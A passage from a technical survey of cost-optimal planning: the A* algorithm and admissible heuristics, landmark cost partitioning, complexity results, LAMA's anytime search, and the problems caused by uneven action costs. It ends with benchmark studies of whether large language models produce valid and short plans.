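The replies under the post mostly agreed, with some reservations. Malte Helmert wrote that nobody knew the state of the art in optimal planning. Jörg Hoffmann welcomed separate tracks but questioned the use of a planner that minimises summed cost and can solve only tiny examples. Patrik Haslum pointed out that entrants in 2006 could not choose the measure, because the simple STRIPS fragment of the planning language had no way to state costs. The default measure applied instead, which amounted to the number of steps. Haslum also mentioned a domain whose encoding ruled out parallel actions. There, planners that minimised the number of actions did better than the SAT planners, which supports Kambhampati's suspicion that the choice of measure had favoured the winners.

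The next competition, in 2008, largely did what Kambhampati had asked. Its Sequential Optimization track required plans with the lowest total cost, and about two thirds of its problem classes had unequal action costs. The International Planning Competition (2008) moved minimising total time to a separate track for actions with durations. According to Abdulaziz, plan cost has been the competitions' main criterion since then. Abdulaziz also built a SAT planner that minimises cost, and it proved some plans optimal that a widely used cost-based method could not.

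### How users state costs

PDDL, the planners' input language, gained a way to state what a plan should minimise in version 2.1. Fox and Long (2003), in *PDDL2.1*, added an optional "metric" field to the problem description. In one of their examples, a truck must get from Rome to Paris and a car from Paris to Rome, using as little fuel as possible. The car has only one route, by way of Berlin, which uses 70 units. The truck can drive directly for 35 or by way of Berlin for 80, so the best plan uses 105 units in all. Because the metric belongs to the problem and not to the actions, a modeller can change it and ask for a new plan without touching the rest of the model. The modeller could, for instance, make the car's fuel count double:

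`(:metric minimize (+ (* 2 (fuel-used car)) (fuel-used truck)))`

The metric can include only quantities that the actions track. A planner cannot minimise distance in this model because no action records how far a vehicle has gone.

This freedom means that some problems have no optimal plan. Suppose the metric is to maximise the fuel left in the tanks, and the model contains a refuelling action with no upper limit. Refuelling once more then improves any plan, so none is optimal. Fox and Long note that no algorithm can decide in general whether a problem with a metric has this defect.

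The 2008 competition's organisers adopted a narrower convention, set out in their *Modeling Action Costs in IPC-2008*, because they did not expect planners, particularly those competing on total cost, to support arbitrary numerical quantities. A single quantity called total-cost starts at 0. Actions can change it only by adding a fixed non-negative amount, and no precondition may refer to it. For the gas leak, evacuating the building would have the extra effect `(increase (total-cost) 60)`, and the problem would end with `(:metric minimize (total-cost))`. Coles and Coles (2013), in *Searching for Good Solutions in Goal-Dense Search Spaces*, report that PDDL 3.1 made the convention part of the standard.

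The restriction also guarantees that a solvable problem has an optimal plan. If a plan passes through the same state twice, removing the actions between the two visits does not raise the total cost, because no action has a negative cost. An optimal plan can therefore be found by comparing only plans that never repeat a state, and there are finitely many of these because the number of states is finite.

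### How A* searches

Even so, there are usually far too many plans to list and compare. The standard way to find the cheapest is the A* algorithm, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) introduced in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. It treats states as points on a map and actions as one-way roads between them, each with a cost. For each state s it computes

f(s) = g(s) + h(s).

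Here g(s) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the initial state to s, and the heuristic h(s) estimates the remaining cost from s to the goal. Their sum estimates the cost of the best plan that passes through s. For road journeys, Hart and colleagues suggest using the straight-line distance to the destination as h, because no road can be shorter.

The algorithm keeps an open list of states that it has reached but not yet explored.

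1. Put the initial state on the open list, with g = 0.
2. Take the state with the smallest f off the list. If several tie, prefer one in which the goal holds.
3. If the goal holds in that state, stop and return the actions that led to it.
4. Otherwise expand the state: apply every applicable action and put the resulting states on the list with their values of f. If A* has already reached one of them, keep only the cheaper route. Go back to step 2.

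The gas leak task is small enough that h can easily be set to the true remaining cost. At the start, h is 9. Once the crew is at building B, asking and repairing remain, so h is 2 + 3 = 5. From location C, the crew must also drive to B, so h is 6 + 2 + 3 = 11. Once the flat is empty, only the repair remains, so h is 3.

| State taken off the list | g + h = f | States that A* adds |
|---|---|---|
| Crew at the depot | 0 + 9 = 9 | crew at B (4 + 5 = 9), crew at location C (5 + 11 = 16) |
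| Crew at B | 4 + 5 = 9 | flat empty (6 + 3 = 9), whole building empty (64 + 3 = 67) |
| Flat empty | 6 + 3 = 9 | leak stopped (9 + 0 = 9) |
| Leak stopped | 9 + 0 = 9 | none, because the goal holds |

The search returns plan A. When it stops, the detour (f = 16) and the evacuation (f = 67) are still on the list, unexpanded. A* also briefly considers plan D, in which the crew evacuates the building even though the flat is already empty, bringing g to 66. It discards that route because it has already found a way to empty the building at a cost of 64.

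With h = 0 everywhere, A* becomes uniform-cost search, which expands states in order of the cost so far. It would also return plan A, but it would first expand location C on the detour, because reaching C costs only 5. The heuristic avoids one expansion here and can avoid many more in larger tasks.

A* has to store every state it visits. Ghallab and colleagues describe an alternative, depth-first branch and bound, that usually needs much less memory. It follows one sequence of actions at a time, keeps the lowest-cost plan found so far, and abandons any sequence whose f is at least as high as that plan's cost. If it found plan A first, it would abandon the evacuation as soon as it computed f = 67. However, it may explore the same state many times.

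### Why A* returns an optimal plan

The guarantee requires h to be admissible, meaning it never exceeds the true remaining cost. Hart and colleagues prove the guarantee roughly as follows.

Let c* be the cost of a cheapest plan, and follow that plan from state to state. As long as A* has not stopped, one of these states is on the open list with the lowest possible g. At the start this is the initial state. Later, look at the states on the plan that A* has expanded at their lowest possible g, and take the one furthest along. When A* expanded it, the next state on the plan also received its lowest possible g. That next state must still be on the list, or else it would be the one furthest along. Call it n. Because h is admissible,

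f(n) = g(n) + h(n) ≤ g(n) + the true remaining cost = c*.

Suppose A* were about to stop at a goal state t reached by a plan costing more than c*. Nothing remains to be done in t, so h(t) = 0 and f(t) = g(t) > c* ≥ f(n). But A* always takes the state with the smallest f, so it would have taken n before t. A* therefore cannot stop with a plan that costs more than c*.

We still need to show that A* stops. Hart and colleagues assume that every action costs at least some fixed amount δ > 0, so A* never expands a state more than c*/δ actions from the start. Classical planning has a finite number of states, so A* stops even if some actions are free.

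If h overestimates the remaining cost, A* can return a plan that does not have the minimum cost. Suppose h were 70 instead of 3 after asking the occupants to leave. That state would then have f = 76. A* would turn to the detour (16), find only a higher-cost way to B, and go on to the evacuation (67). It would then stop the leak at a total cost of 67 and return plan C. However, Ghallab and colleagues state that if h never exceeds the true remaining cost by more than ε, the returned plan costs at most ε more than the minimum.

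Admissibility guarantees the quality of the plan but is a poor guide to the search effort. A heuristic h is consistent if it never drops from one state to the next by more than the cost of the action between them. In their later *Correction to "A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths"*, Hart, Nilsson and Raphael point out that with a consistent heuristic A* never has to expand a state twice, because it has already found the lowest-cost route to a state when it first expands it. They also claimed that even without consistency, A* expands no more states than any comparable algorithm. Karpas and Domshlak (2009), in *Cost-Optimal Planning with Landmarks*, agree with later work by Rina Dechter and Judea Pearl that this claim holds only for consistent heuristics.

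### Where admissible estimates come from

In the trace above, h was the true remaining cost. In practice nobody knows that number, because finding it means solving the planning problem. Planners estimate it by relaxation, which means dropping some of the task's restrictions and solving the easier task that results. Every plan for the original task also works in the easier one, so the easier task's minimum cost cannot be higher than the original's. The straight-line distance comes from dropping the requirement to stay on the roads.

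The most common relaxation in planning is to ignore the delete lists, so that facts, once true, stay true. The cost of the lowest-cost plan in this relaxed task is called h⁺. In the gas leak example, ignoring deletions would leave the crew at both the depot and B. The crew must still get to B, empty the flat and fix the valve, so h⁺ is 9, the true cost. The estimate would be too low if the crew also had to be back at the depot at the end. With a return drive costing 4, the lowest-cost plan would cost 13, but h⁺ would stay at 9 because in the relaxed task the crew never stopped being at the depot.

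Computing h⁺ is NP-hard, as Helmert and Domshlak (2009) note in *Landmarks, Critical Paths and Abstractions*, so planners look for something cheaper. One option, h-max, works out a cost for each fact separately. A fact that already holds costs 0. Any other fact costs as much as the cheapest way to produce it, counting the action and the most expensive of its preconditions. For the gas leak:

- "Crew at B" costs 4.
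- "Flat empty" costs 2 + 4 = 6.
- "Leak stopped" costs 3 + max(4, 6) = 9.

Adding the preconditions' costs instead of taking the maximum would give 3 + 4 + 6 = 13, which is too high because it counts the drive to B twice, once for being at B and once for emptying the flat. Taking the maximum avoids double counting but ignores a lot of work. If the crew had to stop ten such leaks in ten flats of the same building, h-max would still be 9, although the lowest-cost plan would cost 4 + 10 × 5 = 54.

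Landmarks are another source of estimates. Helmert and Domshlak define a landmark as a set of actions of which every plan must contain at least one. A plan must then pay at least the price of the cheapest action in the set. The gas-leak task has these landmarks:

| What every plan must do | Actions that do it | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the valve | fix the valve (3) | 3 |
| Empty the flat | ask the occupants out (2), evacuate the building (60) | 2 |
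| Take a road into B | drive from D to B (4), drive from C to B (6) | 4 |

No action appears in more than one row, so every plan contains at least three different actions from the table and costs at least 3 + 2 + 4 = 9. Plan A costs exactly 9, so the landmarks give a second proof that it is optimal.

Adding the rows is safe only because they do not overlap. Every plan must also leave the depot, by driving either to B (4) or to location C (5). Adding another 4 for this landmark would count the drive from D to B twice and give 13, which is more than plan A costs.

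Cost partitioning avoids this. The planner divides each action's cost among the landmarks it belongs to, so that the shares add up to no more than the full cost. If the drive from D to B contributes 2 to leaving the depot and 2 to entering B, both landmarks have a lowest cost of 2, and the total is again 9. The sum is now admissible because a plan's cost includes the full cost of each of its actions, which is at least the sum of that action's shares.

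The estimate depends on how each action's cost is divided among the facts it produces. Karpas and Domshlak give an example with k actions that cost 1 each. Each action produces one fact that nothing else produces, and all of them also produce a common fact q. Every plan needs all k actions. If each action splits its cost equally between its own fact and q, the estimate is k/2 + 1/2, which for ten actions is 5.5 instead of 10. Assigning the whole cost to the separate facts gives the correct 10. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a sum under constraints, finds the best division in polynomial time. Adding a landmark can lower the estimate under equal sharing, as q does here by reducing it from 10 to 5.5, but never under the best division.

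A planner must also find the landmarks, and deciding whether a set of actions is a landmark can be as hard as planning. Planners therefore use a simpler test, in which they remove the actions and check whether the goal is still reachable, ignoring deletions. If the crew can neither ask the occupants out nor evacuate the building, the flat never becomes empty, so these two actions form a landmark.

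Helmert and Domshlak's LM-Cut heuristic combines landmarks with h-max. It finds a landmark, adds the lowest action cost in that set to the estimate, subtracts the same amount from the cost of every action in the set, and repeats this until h-max is 0. For the gas leak, it would find the valve, then emptying the flat, then the road into B, giving an estimate of 3 + 2 + 4 = 9.

All of these landmark estimates never exceed h⁺, because they rest on the same relaxation. Bonet and Helmert (2010), in *Strengthening Landmark Heuristics via Hitting Sets*, show that h⁺ itself equals the cost of the cheapest set of actions that includes at least one member of every landmark of the relaxed task.

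### How hard the problem is

Good heuristics help with many tasks, but no known method is fast on all of them. Aghighi and Bäckström confirm that deciding whether there is a plan that costs at most k is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. A complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Polynomial memory is enough here because one can guess a plan one action at a time and store only the current state and the cost so far.

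This result is the same for whole-number and fractional costs, and it makes no difference whether some actions are free. One might conclude that the choice of numbers is harmless. Aghighi and Bäckström show otherwise with parameterised complexity, which measures how the difficulty depends on the bound k separately from the size of the task:

| Permitted action costs | Difficulty when k is the parameter |
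|---|---|
| Positive integers | W[2]-complete, the same as finding a plan with the fewest actions |
| Non-negative integers, so that actions may be free | para-NP-hard |
| Positive rational numbers | para-NP-hard |

Both labels indicate a hard problem, but para-NP contains the whole hierarchy of classes to which W[2] belongs. Nobody has proved that para-NP is strictly larger than that hierarchy, so Aghighi and Bäckström call their result a very strong indication, not a proof, that free actions and fractional costs make the problem harder.

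When action costs are positive integers, a bound on a plan's cost also limits its length. For example, a plan that costs at most 9 has at most 9 actions. Replacing each action with an uninterruptible chain of actions that cost 1 each makes the minimum-cost plan the shortest one. Evacuating the building, for instance, becomes a chain of 60 smaller actions.

This link fails when actions can cost 0. If every action costs 0, finding a plan that costs at most 0 just means finding any plan, and deciding whether one exists is already NP-hard, even though k is 0. Fractional costs have a similar effect. If every action costs 1/m, a plan that costs at most 1 can have up to m actions, and m can be very large while k stays at 1. Multiplying all costs by m would make them whole numbers without changing the ranking, but it would also raise the bound from 1 to m.

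Abdulaziz encounters the same problem in practice. A SAT planner can rule out a cheaper plan only if it knows how long such a plan could be. If the planner has found plan B, which costs 16, it can ignore plans with more than eight actions, because every action in the gas-leak task costs at least 2. This argument would fail if some action were free. The simplest remaining bound would be the number of conceivable states minus one, which is 63 for the six facts of the gas leak and roughly doubles with each additional fact.

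Aghighi and Bäckström suggest replacing each cost c(a) with λ·c(a) + b, where λ and b are positive integers. All costs are then positive integers, so the problem returns to the easier class. But the planner now minimises a weighted sum of cost and length, and the plan it returns may not have the lowest original cost. With λ = b = 1, a plan of five zero-cost actions scores 5 and ranks behind a plan with one action of cost 3, which scores 4.

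## Why do working planners return plans that are not the cheapest?

To return a plan as optimal, a planner has to find it and then rule out every cheaper plan. Cushing, Benton and Kambhampati (2011), in *Cost Based Satisficing Search Considered Harmful*, call these steps discovery and proof. Suppose a task has one plan with 10 actions and another with 1,000. Finding the short plan takes effort exponential in 10, but showing that the long plan is not cheaper takes effort exponential in 1,000, because in general a planner can compare the two only by constructing both.

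Results from the 2008 International Planning Competition give an idea of how much harder it is to find a plan and prove it is the cheapest than to find any plan that reaches the goal. In the track for optimal planners, the winner, Gamer, solved 115 of 240 tasks, and a reference planner that ran A* with h = 0 solved 116. In the satisficing track, LAMA solved 251 of 270. The task sets differed, so the comparison is rough.

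Satisficing planners skip the proof. How much their plans then cost depends on how they search.

### Greedy search

Greedy best-first search keeps an open list, as A* does, but always expands the state with the smallest h and ignores g, the cost so far. Suppose that h counts the actions still needed to stop the gas leak:

| State | Actions still needed | Cost so far | Remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|
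| Crew at the depot | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Crew at location C | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Crew at B | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Flat empty | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Whole building empty | 1 | 64 | 3 |

From the depot, the search moves to B. Asking the occupants to leave and evacuating the building then both lead to a state one action from the goal. If the search breaks ties by choosing the state it generated first, the result depends on which of the two actions the modeller listed first. If evacuation comes first, the search returns plan C, at a cost of 67, and stops.

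Estimating cost instead of counting actions would not help here. The last column shows that the remaining cost is 3 either way, because it excludes the evacuation, which the crew has already carried out. Even with a perfect heuristic, greedy search therefore has no basis for choosing between plans A and C.

LAMA breaks such ties in favour of the state reached by the action with the lower cost, so here it selects plan A. Richter and Westphal (2014), in *The LAMA Planner*, explain that comparing the cost of whole paths would take more time or memory. But the rule applies only to ties. If asking took two actions, knocking and then explaining, the evacuation would bring the crew one action closer to the goal than the knock would, and a greedy search that counts actions would choose the evacuation however high its cost.

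### Weighted A*

Weighted A* is a compromise between greedy search and A*. It expands the state with the smallest value of

f′(s) = g(s) + w · h(s),

where the weight w is at least 1. With w = 1 this is ordinary A*. As w grows, the cost so far matters less and the search behaves more like greedy search.

If h is admissible, the plan costs at most w times the minimum c*. The proof follows the one for A*. Until the search stops, some state n on a cheapest plan is on the open list with its lowest possible g. For that state,

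f′(n) = g(n) + w · h(n) ≤ w · (g(n) + h(n)) ≤ w · c*.

The search stops at a goal state t only if f′(t) is no larger than f′(n). Since h(t) = 0, f′(t) is the cost of the plan, so the plan costs at most w · c*.

For the gas leak, a weight of 2 limits the cost to 18. This permits the detour (16) but rules out the evacuation (67), which would need a weight of at least 7.5. The plan returned can cost less than the limit. If h is the true remaining cost from the table, weighted A* returns plan A at any weight, because the evacuated state always scores 58 more than the state in which only the flat is empty.

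### How LAMA keeps improving its plan

LAMA begins with a greedy search to find a plan early. It then runs weighted A* repeatedly with smaller and smaller weights, abandoning any partial plan that already costs as much as the best complete one. If the greedy search had returned plan C, a later run could replace it with plan A. Researchers call this an anytime algorithm because the user can interrupt it and take the best plan so far.

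After finding each improved plan, the planner starts a new search from the initial state. This repeats some work, but Richter and Westphal explain that continuing the old search would mostly vary the last few steps of the plan, while the expensive mistake may lie at the beginning. This is because when a search reaches the goal, its open list is full of states near the end of the plan, which have low values of h. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with an obstacle. The first search goes left and finds a path of cost 6. If the search continues with a lower weight, it explores many more squares on the left and finds another path of cost 6. A restarted search soon turns right and finds the best path, which costs 5.

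The w · c* guarantee does not apply to LAMA, because its estimates are not admissible. LAMA adds 1 to the cost of every action, so it estimates 4 instead of 3 when only the valve remains to be fixed. The extra 1 guides the search where actions are free. Without it, a planner could add free actions forever without raising the score.

### The planner that ignored costs

Since 2008, the International Planning Competition has scored satisficing planners by the quality of their plans. For each task, a planner receives

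score = c* / c,

where c is the cost of its plan and c* is the cost of the best plan known. An unsolved task scores 0. Speed does not matter as long as the planner finishes within 30 minutes. On the gas leak, plan A would score 1, plan B 0.56, and plans C and D 0.13 each.

LAMA won in 2008 with about 236 of a possible 270 points. A baseline that the organisers had entered for comparison had the next-highest score, about 176. According to the International Planning Competition, this program "throws away action costs" and then runs Fast Forward (FF), a planner from 2000. The official runner-up, a version of FF that took costs into account, scored about 169.

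The runner-up solved 225 tasks and the baseline 227, so the runner-up did not lose because it failed to find plans. The runner-up averaged 0.75 points per solved task and the baseline 0.77. The two averages cover different tasks, so the small gap means little, but there is no sign that attention to cost helped.

Richter and Westphal found a similar pattern in LAMA. They ran it on the 2008 tasks with heuristics that estimated the number of remaining actions, the remaining cost, or the sum of the two. They also switched off its landmark heuristic, which counts the conditions that every plan must meet at some point and that the current one has not yet met.

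| What the heuristics estimate | Solved, no landmarks | Score, no landmarks | Solved, with landmarks | Score, with landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 254 | 220 | 254 | 229 |
| Cost | 224 | 194 | 249 | 217 |
| Sum of both | 223 | 201 | 252 | 227 |

Without landmarks, the planner solved 30 fewer tasks when cost guided the search. On the tasks that both versions solved, the cost-guided version's first plans were about 12 per cent cheaper on average, but after 30 minutes of further search the advantage had shrunk to 1 per cent. Repeated searching mattered more than the choice of estimate. It raised the score of the standard version, in the bottom row with landmarks, from 182 for its first plans to 227 for its last.

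The worst results for cost guidance came from a domain about lifts. Moving a slow lift by n floors costs 6 + n, and moving a fast one costs 2 + 3n. Taking one passenger up eight floors in two slow lifts, with a change halfway, costs 10 + 10 = 20, against 26 in a fast lift. The cost-guided version made this comparison for each passenger separately and sent nearly everyone by slow lift. The resulting plans were long, with many changes, and missed the savings from carrying people together. Without landmarks, this version solved 15 of the 30 tasks, while the version that counted actions solved all 30. On the 15 tasks that both solved, the cost-guided version's final plans cost about 50 per cent more.

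Limited space in the lifts was part of the problem. When Richter and Westphal removed the limit, the cost-guided version solved 29 tasks, and its first plans were cheaper more often than they were more expensive.

### The trap of uneven costs

Cushing and colleagues trace such failures to a more general cause, large differences between action costs. The gas leak example illustrates this with two changes. Suppose the occupants refuse to leave, so only an evacuation works. Suppose also that the crew's van holds 20 tools, each on one of two shelves, and that moving a tool to the other shelf costs 1. Rearranging the tools is pointless, but the planner has no rule against it.

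A search in order of cost, with h = 0, reaches the evacuation plan only after considering every state it can reach at a cost below 67. These include all 2²⁰ arrangements of the tools for each of three crew positions (the depot, B and C), or more than three million states. A search in order of the number of actions finds the same three-action plan after considering fewer than 2,000 states.

In general, we can divide all costs by the highest action cost, so that the most expensive action costs 1 and the cheapest costs ε. We assume that b actions are possible in every state, that no two action sequences lead to the same state, and that the cheapest plan has d actions that each cost 1.

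1. The plan costs d, so a search in order of cost must first consider every sequence that costs less than d.
2. If the other actions cost only ε each, such a sequence can contain up to about d/ε actions.
3. With b choices at each step, there are up to about b^(d/ε) such sequences.

A search that tries sequences in order of length would reach the plan after about b^d of them. The two figures are the same when all costs are equal, since ε is then 1. In the gas-leak task, where costs range from 2 to 60, ε is 1/30.

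This bound describes the worst case, but the numbers are also large in a milder case. Suppose each state has four actions, two that cost 1 and two that cost 0.1, and the plan contains five actions of each cost. The plan has 10 actions and costs 5.5. There are about 1.4 million sequences of up to 10 actions. Far more sequences cost less than 5.5, because these include every sequence of up to 54 actions that cost 0.1 each, and there are about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ of those.

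A good heuristic can help the search avoid such detours, but only as far as it is accurate. Cushing and colleagues describe a travel domain in which a flight costs about 10,000 times as much as boarding a plane. If the heuristic leaves out one necessary flight, the correct next step appears worse by the cost of that flight, while a pointless passenger move appears worse by at most twice the cost of boarding. The search may therefore shuffle passengers for 5,000 steps before it tries the flight. In practice it would run out of passenger arrangements first, but eight passengers, four planes and five cities allow 43 million arrangements for each placement of the planes.

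Their remedy is to order the search by number of actions and to use costs in two other places. The heuristic looks for a cheap route to the goal but reports how many actions that route has. The search also drops any path that already costs as much as the best plan found. They modified LAMA in this way and compared the two versions by the competition's measure, shown here as a percentage:

| Domain | LAMA | LAMA ordered by number of actions |
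|---|---|---|
| Passengers meeting in a central city | 70.8 | 83.0 |
| Lifts | 79.2 | 93.6 |
| Woodworking | 76.6 | 64.1 |

With more than about eight passengers in the travel domain, the original LAMA completed only its first, greedy search. The modified version found the same first plan and then improved it. In a second planner, SapaReplan, ordering by number of actions raised the score from 77.8 to 83.4 per cent on two-city problems and from 33.3 to 43.7 per cent on three-city problems.

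Cushing and colleagues picked woodworking as a likely exception because its costs do not vary wildly, and the original LAMA won there by a similar margin. This fits their diagnosis but weakens their conclusion that "as a rule" cost-based search is harmful. Richter and Westphal's results also support a narrower claim. With landmarks, counting actions beat the sum of cost and count by only 229 to 227 over all nine domains. In a computer security domain, the first plans of the cost-guided search without landmarks were 36 per cent cheaper than those of the action-counting search.

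*Surrogate Search As a Way to Combat Harmful Effects* (Cushing, Benton and colleagues, 2017) sets two requirements for a substitute score. It should rise steadily as the plan grows longer and still track the user's real objective. A count of actions meets only the first requirement. The same difficulty arises when a planner minimises total time, because an action that runs alongside others may add nothing to the total.

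### Progress since 2008

The 2011 version of LAMA was the baseline in the satisficing track of the 2023 competition. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) reports that LAMA scored 68.8. Only three entrants did better, and the joint winners, Scorpion Maidu and Levitron, scored 71.9 and 71.8. No entrant beat LAMA in the agile track, which rewards speed and ignores plan quality. The organisers caution that seven domains cannot represent all planning tasks.

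One of those domains, which involves assigning the parts of a quantum program to a physical circuit, shows why satisficing planners remain in use. Taitler and colleagues observe that finding a plan there is fairly easy, but finding one close to optimal is still hard.

The 2023 organisers also changed the measure slightly. For most tasks, they computed an optimal plan themselves and used its cost as c*. In 2008, c* was the lowest cost anyone had found, so a planner's score could fall when someone found a better plan. LAMA's 2008 total dropped from 236 to 227 after Richter and Westphal found lower-cost plans.

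Because LAMA had performed so well, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) asked in *Planner Museum* whether the field had advanced at all. They collected 29 planners from competitions between 1998 and 2023, got them running on modern computers and tested them on 42 domains. FF, from 2000, solved 537 tasks. The 2008 version of LAMA solved 644, the 2011 version 781 and Levitron 953. Every competition since 2008 produced a planner that solved more tasks than any before it.

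These figures don't measure plan cost. Lequen and colleagues removed action costs from the tasks so that the oldest planners could be included, and they counted only solved tasks because that was the only measure that all the planners were designed to do well on. They leave plan quality to future work. The 2023 scores suggest slower progress on quality, since the winners scored about 4 per cent higher than a planner from 2011, but those scores also depend on how many tasks each planner solved.

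### Deleting redundant actions

A user who already has a plan can try to improve it without planning again from scratch. The simplest way is to delete actions that the plan does not need. In 1992, Fink and Yang defined three increasingly strict senses in which a plan's actions can be justified. Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp (2025), in *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning*, state them roughly as follows:

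- A plan is backward justified if every action contributes to the goal, either directly or by supplying a fact that a later contributing action uses.
- A plan is well-justified if deleting any single action makes it invalid.
- A plan is perfectly justified if it is minimal in Ghallab and colleagues' sense, so that deleting any one or more actions makes it invalid.

A plan can be well-justified without being perfectly justified when its useless actions depend on each other. Suppose a robot arm has to put block B on block A, and its plan is to pick up block C, stack it on D, pick up B and stack it on A. Deleting only the first action leaves the arm with no block to stack on D. Deleting only the second leaves it holding C, so it cannot pick up B. The plan is therefore well-justified, but it is not perfectly justified because the arm can skip both actions.

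Nakhost and Müller (2010), in *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search*, describe a fast method for deleting actions, which Salerno and colleagues identify as a rediscovery of one by Fink and Yang. Action elimination goes through the plan from the beginning and tentatively removes one action at a time, along with any later actions that can no longer happen without it. If the rest still achieves the goal, the deletion stands. Otherwise the method restores what it removed. For plan D, in which the crew asks the occupants out and then evacuates the building anyway, it works like this:

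1. Without the drive to B, no other action is applicable and the leak continues, so the drive stays.
2. Without the request to the occupants, the crew can still evacuate the building and fix the valve, so the request goes.
3. The evacuation is now the only action that empties the flat, and fixing the valve is the only one that stops the leak, so both stay.

The result is plan C. Action elimination has saved 2 and kept the action that costs 60, because the request happened to come first.

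Balyo, Chrpa and Kilani (2014), in *On Different Strategies for Eliminating Redundant Actions from Plans*, present a variant that takes costs into account. It calculates how much each possible deletion would save, makes the one that saves the most, and repeats. It deletes the evacuation from plan D, saving 60 and leaving plan A, which costs 9.

The variant can still miss the cheapest plan, because it considers only one deletion at a time. Suppose the repair requires two empty flats, and the plan moves each household to a hotel at a cost of 40 and then evacuates the building for 60. Deleting the evacuation saves 60, while deleting either hotel stay saves only 40, so the variant deletes the evacuation. The crew then pays 80 for hotels, when deleting both hotel stays would have left only the 60 for the evacuation.

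A minimal reduction is the cheapest plan that can be made by only deleting actions from an existing plan. Finding one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Balyo and colleagues translate the problem into a weighted logical formula and pass it to a general-purpose solver. Salerno and colleagues turn the problem into another planning task. In their simplest formulation, a planner goes through the original plan in order and either applies or skips each action. An optimal solution to this task gives a minimal reduction.

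They also speed up the search by identifying actions that every reduction must keep. In plan D, only the drive brings the crew to B and only the last action stops the leak, so both must stay. That leaves only the request and the evacuation to check.

Salerno and colleagues tested their methods on 700 plans from five planners that aim to find a plan as fast as possible. With the simplest formulation, they found a minimal reduction for 683 of the plans within 30 minutes each. On average, about 4 per cent of the actions in LAMA's plans were redundant, compared with 12 per cent for Madagascar and almost 23 per cent for YAHSP3. In one domain, about a robot that mixes drinks, LAMA's figure rose to 18 per cent. These percentages are shares of actions, not of cost. A single redundant action can account for most of a plan's cost, as plan D shows.

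### Replacing steps

Deletion cannot improve plan B or plan C, since each of their actions is necessary to the rest. The crew has to replace the detour with the direct road, or the evacuation with a request. Nakhost and Müller's second method, plan neighbourhood graph search, can find such replacements:

1. List every state that the plan passes through.
2. Run a small search from each of these states and stop it after a fixed number of new states.
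3. Combine all the states and actions found, including those of the original plan, into one graph.
4. Find the cheapest path in that graph from the initial state to a state where the goal holds.

For plan B, one new state per search is enough. The search from the depot finds the direct drive to B, and plan A is then the cheapest path through the combined graph. Two new states per search are enough for plan C. Starting with the crew at B, the search first reaches the state where only the flat is empty, and then the one where the leak is stopped. If time remains, the method doubles the limit and starts again from the improved plan.

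The two methods complement each other. Replacing one part of a plan can make earlier preparations redundant, and action elimination can then remove them. Nakhost and Müller tested both methods on four older domains, using plans from Arvand, a planner that explores at random. On a measure like the competition's, the plans scored 81 before any improvement, 110 after action elimination, 153 after the neighbourhood search and 167 after alternating the two. FF's plans contained less waste. They scored 112 before any improvement, 113 after action elimination and 127 after both methods together.

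On the 2008 competition's tasks, the combination beat the best published plan in 60 of 270 cases. Improving a finished plan can be a better use of time than further planning. When Nakhost and Müller divided LAMA's 30 minutes between the two, the best split was 24 minutes of planning and 6 of improvement.

Neither method guarantees how close its result is to the optimum, though any bound on the original plan still holds for the improved one. Both work best when a task consists of loosely connected parts, such as separate deliveries, so that changing one part leaves the rest intact. They improved almost nothing in the computer-security domain because they search only near the existing plan. If the gas company could shut off the supply through a series of ten cheap steps at its control room, a small search around plan C would never find them.

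## Do language models find efficient plans or only valid ones?

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Given a planning task, it can write a plan directly, without running any of the search methods described so far. Researchers have mostly tested whether such plans are valid. Testing efficiency also means asking whether the model finds a short or low-cost plan, whether it can tell that no better one exists, and whether it weighs unstated costs. Recent models often find short plans when a task has a simple structure. There is much less evidence that they can recognise a shortest plan or that they take unstated costs into account.

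### Valid plans

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks in eight domains and checked every plan with the validator VAL. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, while the conventional planners had 30 minutes per task. The researchers also ran an obscured version, in which random strings replaced all the names of actions, facts and objects. This makes no difference to a conventional planner, but it deprives a language model of the meaning of the words. The 2026 version of the study gives these results:

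| Planner or model | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, obscured names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in domains with repetitive action patterns. It solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of 45 tasks about planetary rovers, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 31. It often identified four of the eight domains in its reasoning even when the names were obscured, so familiarity may have helped there. In the four domains it never identified, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total when the names were obscured.

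In these figures, any valid plan counts as a success. The prompt included a checklist about format and validity but no instruction to keep the plan short. In Blocksworld, where a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, Gemini's reasoning often followed a simple method of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from scratch. This always works but can take far more actions than necessary. Suppose ten blocks already form the right tower and an eleventh, lying on the table, belongs on top. Picking it up and stacking it takes two actions. Gemini's method would add 18 actions to dismantle the tower and 18 to rebuild it, for a total of 38.

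The study's figures on plan length allow one direct comparison. LAMA solved all 45 tasks in a domain about lifts, with plans of at most 1,438 actions each. GPT-5 solved one of these tasks with a plan of 1,729 actions, which must have been at least 20 per cent longer than LAMA's plan for the same task.

### Short plans in Blocksworld

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, which Bernd Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in April 2026, does measure plan length. They designed families of Blocksworld tasks in which a formula gives the length of the shortest plan. In most of them, each goal block (a block that belongs in the required tower) starts in a different stack. The shortest plan then has

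2 · (number of blocks lying on top of goal blocks) + 2 · (number of goal blocks − 1)

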